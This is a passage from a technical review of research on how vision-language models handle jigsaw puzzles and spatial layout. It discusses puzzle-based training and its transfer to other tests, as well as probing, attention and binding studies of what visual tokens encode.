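The design of the reward also matters. A random answer to a 3×3 puzzle has a 1 in 362,880 chance of being right, so under an all-or-nothing reward, the attempts in nearly every group would all score zero. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs*, found that their 7B model failed to learn 3×3 puzzles from such a reward. They instead gave 1 for a complete solution and otherwise 0.2 times the share of pieces in the right place. An answer with seven of nine pieces right scores about 0.16, which is more than a worse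 attempt but far less than a full solution.

### Learning the outlines

In their JigShape test, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on jigsaws with tabs and blanks, giving each model a single pass through 6,500 solved puzzles of four sizes. The table shows piece accuracy in percent on new pictures. As before, the "flat edges only" column shows the calculated score of a solver that uses only the straight outer edges.

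| Grid | Training puzzles | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 12B | Flat edges only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 3,000 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 56.3 | 6.3 |
| 8×8 | 2,000 | 27.3 | 33.6 | 14.1 | 1.6 |
| 12×12 | 1,000 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| 16×16 | 500 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

Both trained models completely solved about 90% of the 4×4 puzzles, compared with 26.4% for GPT-5.5 without training. The trained models must have learned more than how to spot flat edges, because they correctly placed 95% to 96% of the middle pieces, which have none.

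On 4×4 puzzles with straight cuts, Qwen's piece accuracy fell to 10.0% and Gemma's to 13.8%. The models had learned to rely on the pieces' outlines, which were the easiest clue in the training puzzles. Most of the picture was still there, so they should have done fairly well if they had mainly been matching it across the joins.

The test probably exaggerates this reliance somewhat. Neither model had been trained on rectangular pieces, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliarity. Both models also still made some use of the picture. Without tabs, Qwen's answers kept 31% of true neighbours together and Gemma's kept 35%, compared with 20% by chance and 26% for GPT-5.5. The two models could partly identify which pieces belonged together but were poor at positioning them, whereas GPT-5.5 placed more pieces correctly (23.9%).

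On 12×12 puzzles, both models did worse than a solver using only flat edges would. Gemma placed 40% of the corners correctly, 8% of the other border pieces and 2% of the middle pieces. The flat-edge solver would place all the corners correctly and, by guessing along each side, 10% of the other border pieces. Gemma's method for small puzzles had evidently stopped working, including the simplest part of it.

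On the largest puzzles, the models may not have produced valid arrangements. Random arrangements of 256 pieces put 1.5% of true neighbours side by side, but both models scored 0.00%. This would happen if they assigned many pieces to the same few squares. Some of the failure may therefore come from difficulty writing a consistent list of 256 positions.

Li and colleagues conclude that the architecture itself prevents these models from solving large puzzles. Their main evidence is a second training run for Qwen, which used 20,000 puzzles and gave extra weight to the larger grids. Scores fell on every grid, including 4×4, where accuracy dropped from 97% to 56%. Because the model had already shown that it could learn 4×4 puzzles, a problem with the training run would explain this better than a limit of the architecture.

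The original run was also short, using only 2,000 of the nearly 23,000 available 8×8 training puzzles. Zhang and colleagues' models needed many passes through their data before reinforcement learning helped. More training might not be enough for puzzles with 64 or 144 pieces, but this experiment doesn't settle the question.

### Gains on other visual tasks

If puzzle training teaches a model something general about layout, its scores should also rise on tests without puzzles. Zeng and colleagues report that AGILE modestly raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on nine other visual tests, from 62.1% to 65.2%. The larger 72B model still scored higher, at 69.6%, without any puzzle training.

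Copying Gemini's solutions accounts for one of the 3.1 points. Reinforcement learning alone gave a gain of 1.8 points. Some training pictures came from the same sources as at least four of the nine tests. The average gain was 3.8 points on those four and 2.4 on the other five. This overlap may not matter much, because the model was trained only on shuffled pictures, without the test questions.

Jigsaws were about as useful for training as ordinary questions about photographs. With 20,000 examples of each, the model averaged 64.9% after training on jigsaws and 64.7% after training on the questions, and an equal mix reached 65.5%. The main advantage of jigsaws is that nobody has to write the answers.

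Wu and colleagues trained the same model on 3×3 puzzles made from 118,000 photographs. Its average score across their 13 tests rose from 58.9% to 62.1%, and every test improved, by 1.1 to 6.1 points. Training on 2×2 puzzles helped less. Supervised fine-tuning on 3×3 puzzles raised the average by only 1.2 points and lowered the score on one object-locating test by 5.3 points.

Not every experiment found such gains. Jigsaw-R1's two-piece puzzles raised the direct-answering 7B model's average on four tests by just 0.1 points.

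Xie, Tonioni and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative study of transfer, *SSL-R1*. They repeated Wu and colleagues' training and found a similar gain of 2.9 points. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B separately on five kinds of puzzle and tested each version on the other kinds. The table shows some of the results, in percent. Point matching means finding six marked points again after a program has distorted the picture and shuffled their labels.

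| Trained on | 2×2 jigsaws | 3×3 jigsaws | Point matching | Average of 13 visual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.9 |
| 3×3 jigsaws | 56.7 | 31.2 | 0.1 | 56.8 |
| Point matching | 6.7 | 0.0 | 92.2 | 57.0 |
| Judging how far a picture is rotated | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 56.7 |
| Finding the most similar picture | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 56.5 |
| Choosing the missing region | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 56.3 |

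Every kind of training raised the general average by 1.5 to 2.1 points, including four kinds that left the score on 3×3 jigsaws at zero. The benefit of jigsaw training on other tests therefore can't depend much on the ability to rebuild a layout. Practice at examining pictures closely, in any task, would explain it at least as well. The puzzles seem to complement one another, because training on all five together raised the 3B model's average by 3.4 points and the 7B model's by 3.8.

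Point matching also helps to rule out the explanation that the jigsaw gains came only from learning the answer format. Like a jigsaw, it requires an ordering that uses every number exactly once. The model that learned point matching could write such orderings and locate small details in two pictures, but it solved no 3×3 jigsaws.

Models improved most on tests that resembled their training. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained the 7B model to rank six marked points by distance from the camera. Its score rose by 17 points on a depth-comparison test and by 15 on one other spatial test, but by only 0.7 to 3.3 on the remaining six.

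### What a small model's success can prove

Zhang and colleagues' results show that models of this kind have some capacity to solve small grids, and that nine pieces are probably not too many for them to keep track of. The untrained models' failure on these puzzles must come from something that a few thousand to a few hundred thousand training attempts can change.

The improvement could still come from the encoder, since training can change how it processes a picture as well as how the language part uses the result. In AGILE, the encoder stayed frozen while the model learned by copying solutions, so the language part must account for the rise from 9.5% to 22.0%. Reinforcement learning, which brought most of the improvement, may have changed both. A clearer test would be to train one copy of a model with the encoder frozen and another with the language part frozen, then compare their scores.

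The trained models may also solve jigsaws by matching colours across the cuts, as older programs do, without understanding much of the scene. When Wu and colleagues trained a model to put video clips in order, they trimmed 5% of the frames from each end of every clip to guard against a similar shortcut. Their picture puzzles had no such gap between pieces. Puzzles with worn edges, like the GAP puzzles modelled on fragments from Pompeii, would show whether a trained vision-language model can solve jigsaws without matching borders.

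Poor transfer between grid sizes is another reason to doubt that training teaches models a general ability to work out layouts. Xie and colleagues trained a model on nine-piece puzzles, but it solved only 57% of four-piece puzzles, which should be much easier.

None of these experiments trained the larger models that did badly without practice. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's low scores show what it could do with an unfamiliar task, and the success of smaller Qwen models after training suggests that it could probably learn small jigsaws. Whether its extra size would help it learn larger jigsaws is untested.

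## Measurements inside the models

Training improved small models' jigsaw scores but did not show which part of the model had kept them low. In open models, researchers can check whether the visual tokens record where things are and whether the language part uses that information. They have usually found more layout information in the tokens than the models' answers suggest.

### Three ways to look inside

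A probe is a small classifier. It can be as simple as Wh + b, where h is an internal vector and W and b are numbers learned from examples. A researcher might train a probe on tokens from 90 pictures to tell whether an object is first, second or third in a row, then test it on new pictures. If it succeeds, the tokens contain the object's position, but the model may not use it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the probe may be too simple or may have been trained on too few examples.

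Another method is to replace a component and see how the scores change, most cleanly by swapping parts between two versions of the same model. Cui and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and SpatialLadder, a version with extra spatial training. SpatialLadder's language part kept the whole gain in accuracy on two-object relations when paired with the original encoder. The original language part, paired with SpatialLadder's encoder, was 4.1 points less accurate than the original model. The extra training therefore improved the language part, at least for these questions, though the original language part may also have had trouble using vectors from an encoder it was not trained with.

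The third method changes a model's internal vectors while it is running. A researcher might copy the vectors from one picture into the model's processing of another. If the answer changes to match the first picture, those vectors influence the answer. But almost any damage to a model changes some answers, and when a question has only two options, a change caused by damage can look like one caused by the copied information.

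In their main experiment, Cui and colleagues left every pixel unchanged but gave each patch the encoder's position code for the mirror-image column, so that a cup on the left carried codes from the right. Three open models then gave the same answer as for a picture that was actually flipped on 84% to 93% of left-right questions. Other rearrangements of the column codes changed 60% to 74% of answers when they reversed the order of the two objects, but also 19% to 50% when they kept the order. These figures cover only questions that the models had answered correctly for both the original and the flipped picture. The encoder's position codes clearly affect the models' left-right answers, but part of the effect of mirroring them is probably just disruption.

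### Changing the encoder

In their LLaVA experiments, Alam and colleagues replaced the encoder and retrained the model each time, keeping the 7-billion-parameter language model and the training data the same. SigLIP and SigLIP2, like CLIP, learn mainly by matching images to captions. AIMv2 learns by generating image patches and text, which should do more to preserve local detail. Alam and colleagues also tested each encoder with a two-dimensional position code in the language model, so that attention could use a token's row and column.

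The table shows scores in percent, first without the two-dimensional code and then with it. VSR consists of true-or-false spatial statements about photographs, TopViewRS uses views from above, and CountBenchQA tests counting.

| Encoder | CV-Bench 2D | VSR | TopViewRS | CountBenchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.0 → 44.3 | 55.8 → 57.2 | 38.4 → 28.3 | 46.8 → 29.0 |
| SigLIP | 41.2 → 42.5 | 54.9 → 57.7 | 34.9 → 29.5 | 58.1 → 48.3 |
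| SigLIP2 | 44.2 → 41.5 | 52.7 → 56.5 | 37.1 → 33.0 | 53.2 → 40.2 |
| AIMv2 | 46.6 → 43.2 | 56.2 → 60.3 | 33.9 → 33.8 | 73.9 → 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, for comparison | 75.4 | 89.1 | 45.6 | 89.1 |

AIMv2 was far better than CLIP at counting, but it was no better at relations in general. According to the paper's text, AIMv2 had the best CV-Bench score among the LLaVA versions, but CLIP's score is higher in the paper's table. With every encoder, the two-dimensional code raised the VSR score and lowered the counting score. The best VSR score was 60.3%, not far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing on true-or-false questions.

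Neither change solved the problem, probably in part because the training data stayed the same. A better encoder may supply more information about layout, but the language part still has to learn to use it. The position code may also have added little because the encoder already writes positions into the tokens. Alam and colleagues plan to test whether the position code conflicts with the language part's own numbering of tokens.

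The experiment may also understate what a good encoder can do. Alam and colleagues' CLIP version scored 33.2% on GQA, a general test about photographs, and 49.0% on CV-Bench. *Beyond Semantics* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 61% and 56.6% for the ordinary LLaVA-1.5. Alam and colleagues shrank every picture to 256 by 256 pixels and did not test the effect of resolution. With a baseline this weak, differences of a few points between encoders mean little.

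### What the visual tokens contain

Probes provide more direct evidence. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Kelly Cui, Prakash and colleagues made pictures of three objects in a row or column and trained probes on the visual tokens just before they entered the language model. The probes identified each object's position almost perfectly in new pictures.

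The probes also worked on the empty background. They predicted "first" from tokens above and below the leftmost object, so their predictions formed vertical strips across the picture. Kelly Cui and colleagues tested whether the model used these strips by swapping the left and right strips between pictures while keeping the colours the same. The model's answer switched to the object on the other side. When they swapped only the tokens covering the objects, the answer did not reliably switch.

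They then removed the encoder's order information by replacing each object's tokens with tokens from a picture of that object alone in the centre, and the background tokens with tokens from an empty picture. Accuracy fell sharply but stayed above chance. The middle layers of the language part had derived a separate order from the sequence of tokens, and this served as a weaker backup for the encoder's signal.

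In the most informative experiment, which used 2,687 ordinary photographs from COCO, Kelly Cui and colleagues added the directions learned by their probes to every visual token. Accuracy on left-right and above-below questions rose from 53% to 72% for Gemma-3-4B and from 60% to 82% for Qwen2-VL-2B. This corrected 40% of Gemma's earlier mistakes and 54% of Qwen's, compared with only 10% and 13% when they added random directions.

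The added vectors differed between pictures only in strength, so they contained no information about where anything was. The tokens must already have contained the layout that the models used to correct their answers. Choosing the best strength for each question probably overstates the gains, but they persisted when the researchers chose the strength on separate pictures.

### Present in the picture, missing from the search result

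CLIP-type training could still be at fault. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) tested ten CLIP-type encoders on their original task, matching pictures with captions. Given a photograph of a dog and a sofa, such an encoder performs at chance when choosing between "a dog to the left of a sofa" and the reverse.

Pooling condenses an encoder's grid of patch vectors into a single vector. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou took the pooled vector for a photograph, subtracted the one for its mirror image and halved the result. This cancels what the two pictures share and leaves only what changes with a flip. A probe could use this remainder to tell left from right in 77% to 99% of simple two-object photographs, depending on the encoder.

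When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested encoders on photographs and their mirror images, whether the caption said "left" or "right" made no real difference to which image the encoder chose. They then searched a million captions per encoder for wording that would select the correct image, and found it for only one of the ten encoders. They call this an access failure, meaning that the image vector contains the left-right relation but comparing the vector with a caption can't recover it.

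Their other test showed a different fault. They pasted two objects onto a plain background and made four versions of each picture, with one object to the right of, below, to the left of or above the other. The pooled vector nearly always showed whether the pair was horizontal or vertical, but for nine of the ten encoders it did not show which object was on which side. A simple calculation on the unpooled patches still identified the correct arrangement out of four in 81% to 99% of cases.

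That calculation also fixes the problem without any training. In a picture divided into three columns at positions −1, 0 and 1, "dog" might match the columns with strengths 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and "sofa" with strengths 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Multiplying each strength by its column's position and adding the results gives −0.8 + 0 + 0.1 = −0.7 for the dog and −0.1 + 0 + 0.7 = 0.6 for the sofa. The dog's total is lower, so it is further left. If the objects swap places, the order of the totals reverses.

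On a collection of 118,287 photographs, this raised the ten encoders' accuracy at telling a correct picture from one with the same kinds of objects in reversed positions. For left and right, accuracy rose from 51–53% to 81–96%. However, the program had to be given the two objects and the relation separately. When it had to extract them from ordinary sentences, average accuracy was only 63%.

Training on more spatial captions did not fix the access failure. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on about 374,000 pictures, varying the share of captions that stated a true spatial relation up to 100%. Accuracy stayed at about 50% throughout. Even when every caption was spatial, the models gave "left" and "right" captions nearly identical vectors. Adding position to the captions was evidently not enough here, although Kamath and colleagues had traced CLIP's weakness to captions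 that leave it out.

These results don't transfer directly to chat models, which pass a grid of patch vectors to the language model instead of one pooled vector. But they show that an encoder trained like CLIP can keep the layout of two objects in its patch vectors. An encoder's failure on the usual caption-matching test is therefore poor evidence that a chat model using it lacks the layout.

### Information that the language part does not use

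In an October 2026 experiment, researchers looked for the fault in a larger model. They showed models two opposite views of an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks and asked how many blocks of each colour it contained. People got every count right for 93.3% of objects, the best of 16 models for 7.2%, and Qwen3.5-27B for 3.0%.

A probe trained on the vectors entering Qwen3.5-27B's language part recovered all the counts for 65.0% of the same objects. In Google's Gemma4-31B, a similar probe on the encoder's output reached 44.7%, while the model itself scored 4.0%.

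Earlier probes, trained on averaged vectors from only 100 objects, never got more than 3.5% of objects right. That result alone would have wrongly suggested that the encoders had lost the counts. The successful probes had 800 training objects and could focus on particular patches.

Comparing 65.0% with 3.0% somewhat favours the probe, because only the probe had been trained on the task. When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 800 objects, its score rose to 68.6%, slightly higher than the probe's. They trained only the language part, not the encoder, so the improvement must have come from better use of the vectors the language part was already receiving. This supports both the idea that the language part leaves information unused and the idea that models lack training on such tasks, which may be the same problem.

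The model's new counting skill did not carry over even to a closely related question. When asked which colours were most common, the trained model was right for 35.0% of objects when it looked at the pictures and 74.2% when it received its own counts as text. For objects whose blocks it had counted perfectly, the scores were 40.8% and 99.4%. Learning to extract information in one format had not made it available for other uses, much as jigsaw training often failed to carry over to larger grids.

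Counting coloured blocks requires combining two views without counting a block twice, though it is a different task from arranging pieces. The same model got 52.4% right when the blocks appeared as separate flat tiles, so much of the difficulty comes from the three-dimensional presentation.

### Shuffled tokens and misplaced attention

In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi and colleagues tested whether the language part of LLaVA-1.5 uses the order of the visual tokens. They randomly shuffled all 576 tokens after the encoder had finished. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 58.6% on GQA and from 56.6% to 56.3% on CV-Bench. They say the model treats the picture as a "bag of tokens", a collection without an arrangement.

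However, shuffling the tokens doesn't remove the layout if the encoder has written each token's position into its vector, as Kelly Cui and colleagues' probes indicate for other models. The language part can then still read the position wherever the token ends up in the sequence. The benchmarks may also be too easy, with questions that require little information about layout. When Qi and colleagues retrained the model to use a single visual token for the whole picture, its score dropped by at most 8.5% on the three tests they used.

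Qi and colleagues argue that the visual vectors are so long that they drown out the position signal in attention. A vector's length, or norm, measures how large its numbers are. In LLaVA-1.5, visual vectors are usually 10 to 100 times as long as those for words. Retraining the model with shorter visual vectors raised its score from 56.6% to 59.3% on drawings of coloured shapes, where general knowledge is no help. Adding vectors from earlier levels of the encoder, which keep more local detail, raised it to 64.8%. Most of the gain came with this extra detail, so vector length seems to be a small part of the problem.

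*Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines where LLaVA-1.5 directs its attention as it answers. Visual tokens made up about 90% of the input but received only about 10% of the attention. Increasing the attention to all of them equally did not help, and where the attention fell mattered more. At one middle layer, the overlap between the model's attention and the objects in the question was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one about 95% of the time.

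This led to a fix called AdaptVis, which adjusts the model's attention while it is answering. When the model gives its answer a high probability, AdaptVis concentrates attention on the parts of the image that already receive the most. When the probability is low, it spreads attention more widely. On simple staged photographs, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 84.9% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 48.2% to 98.2% for LLaVA-1.6. The encoder and the pictures were unchanged, so the visual tokens must have contained enough information to answer most of these questions.

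The gains were much smaller on ordinary photographs with two objects, from 58.2% to 59.9% and from 41.8% to 47.7%. AdaptVis also needs tuning on solved examples, and the best settings vary with the type of picture and question. The 50-point gain is therefore better evidence of what the tokens contained than of how well the method would work in practice.

*Attention in Space* (2026) reports that only a few attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, specialise in spatial tasks. Disabling these heads lowers accuracy, and strengthening them raises it. However, *Seeing but Not Believing* found that models often attend to the relevant part of a picture and still answer wrongly.

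### Keeping track of what goes where

A model can represent every object and every position and still mix up which object is in which position. Keeping track of these pairings is called binding, and a small calculation shows how a model can lose them.

Suppose a program represents "mug" as (1, 0, 0), "plate" as (0, 1, 0) and "left of" as (0, 0, 1), and encodes a sentence by adding up its words:

- mug left of plate: (1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1)
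- plate left of mug: (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1) + (1, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 1)

The results are identical, so no later processing can tell the sentences apart. Longer vectors wouldn't help, because the order of addition doesn't change a sum.

The program can avoid this by marking each object's role. Let the first two numbers show which object the sentence locates (mug, plate), the next two show which object it uses as the reference point (mug, plate), and the last stand for "left of":

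- mug left of plate: (1, 0, 0, 1, 1)
- plate left of mug: (0, 1, 1, 0, 1)

Now the two sentences differ. But some kinds of marking don't preserve which object goes with which position. If the program adds a position vector to each object's vector and then sums the results, (mug + left side) + (plate + right side) equals (plate + left side) + (mug + right side). This would explain why Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's pooled vectors recorded both objects and the line they were on, but not which object was where. Chat models partly avoid the problem because each object keeps its own tokens, with its position code attached.

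A model with 100 kinds of object and 16 positions needs 116 vectors if it represents objects and positions separately, but 1,600 if each combination gets its own vector. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) calls the first kind of code compositional and the second conjunctive. Compositional codes also work for new combinations, but they can interfere with one another when several objects share features. The paper traces binding errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to this kind of interference in attention.

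Research on human vision has found that people who have to judge a crowded scene quickly sometimes report a red square when they saw a green square and a red circle. They avoid such mistakes by attending to one object at a time. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same kind of error.

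In one task, the models always correctly said whether a picture contained a green circle among up to 50 red ones. In another, they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, which shared either its shape or its colour. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. In a third task, the models described whole scenes, and they made the most mistakes when many objects shared a colour with one neighbour and a shape with another.

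The number of objects alone therefore can't explain these errors. In a jigsaw, many pieces may show nearly the same sky or grass, so a model could fail with 64 pieces because similar ones interfere with one another, even if it could keep track of 64 very different ones. However, Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024 and looked only at their answers, so they inferred the interference without measuring it inside the models.

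In later work, *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that vision-language models bind features with a kind of index that depends on an object's position rather than its identity. They traced binding errors to failures of this index. Kelly Cui and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen2-VL-7B when they copied its internal state from one picture of three squares to another. Copying at layers 20 to 22 transferred the position of the correct square, so the model named whichever colour was there in the new picture. From layer 23 on, copying transferred the colour itself. The model evidently works out the square's position before it looks up the colour.

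Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, summarizing earlier research, write that CLIP-type models combine concepts almost by simple addition, and that binding works only to the extent that training covers the combinations. Uselis and colleagues' findings with small image classifiers are consistent with this.

Some left-right errors look like binding failures too. In most of the remaining mistakes in Enhao Cui and colleagues' tests, the model gave the same relation whichever object the question asked about. For example, it might say that the cup is left of the plate and that the plate is left of the cup. But the model could equally have failed to locate one object or ignored the reference object.

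### Conflicting results and the step to jigsaws

Alam and colleagues conclude that spatial performance depends mainly on the choice of encoder, while the probing studies find that the tokens already contain the layout. Both can be right if encoders differ in how easily the language part of the model can use the information they record. Kelly Cui and colleagues corrected many answers by strengthening an existing signal. A new encoder could improve answers in the same way, without recording any more information.

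The evidence on token order is harder to reconcile. In the models that Enhao Cui and colleagues tested, reversing the order of the visual tokens changed at most 2% to 3% of left-right answers, which agrees with the small effect in *Beyond Semantics*. But they also cite an experiment in which shuffling sharply lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on a synthetic test without shortcuts. When they split a picture into two halves and encoded each separately, swapping the halves in the sequence also lowered InternVL3-2B's accuracy. The language part may rely on order mainly when the encoder's signal is missing or incomplete, as in the backup that Kelly Cui and colleagues found.

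The attention studies differ on whether a wrong answer means the model attended to the wrong part of the image. They used different models and questions. Finding the relevant part of an image may be enough to read a sign but not to compare the positions of two objects.

Most of these measurements come from open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, and the key results on left and right concern two or three clearly separate objects. The block-counting experiment used larger models but tested counting. Researchers outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can't run such probes on GPT, Claude or Gemini because those models' internal signals are not public. Campbell and colleagues could therefore test them only by their outputs. Any claim that a proprietary model fails at jigsaws because its language part does not use the layout is an inference from smaller models. Some newer proprietary models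 also solve nearly all the puzzles in a standard set.

Jigsaws also require different information, such as whether the picture at one piece's edge continues at another's, and none of these studies looked for that in the visual tokens. A researcher could look for it directly in an open model such as Qwen3-VL by training a probe to tell from the tokens of two pieces whether they were neighbours in the original photograph. The researcher would then test the probe on new photographs that the model fails to reassemble. If the probe succeeded, the encoder would not be the cause of those failures.
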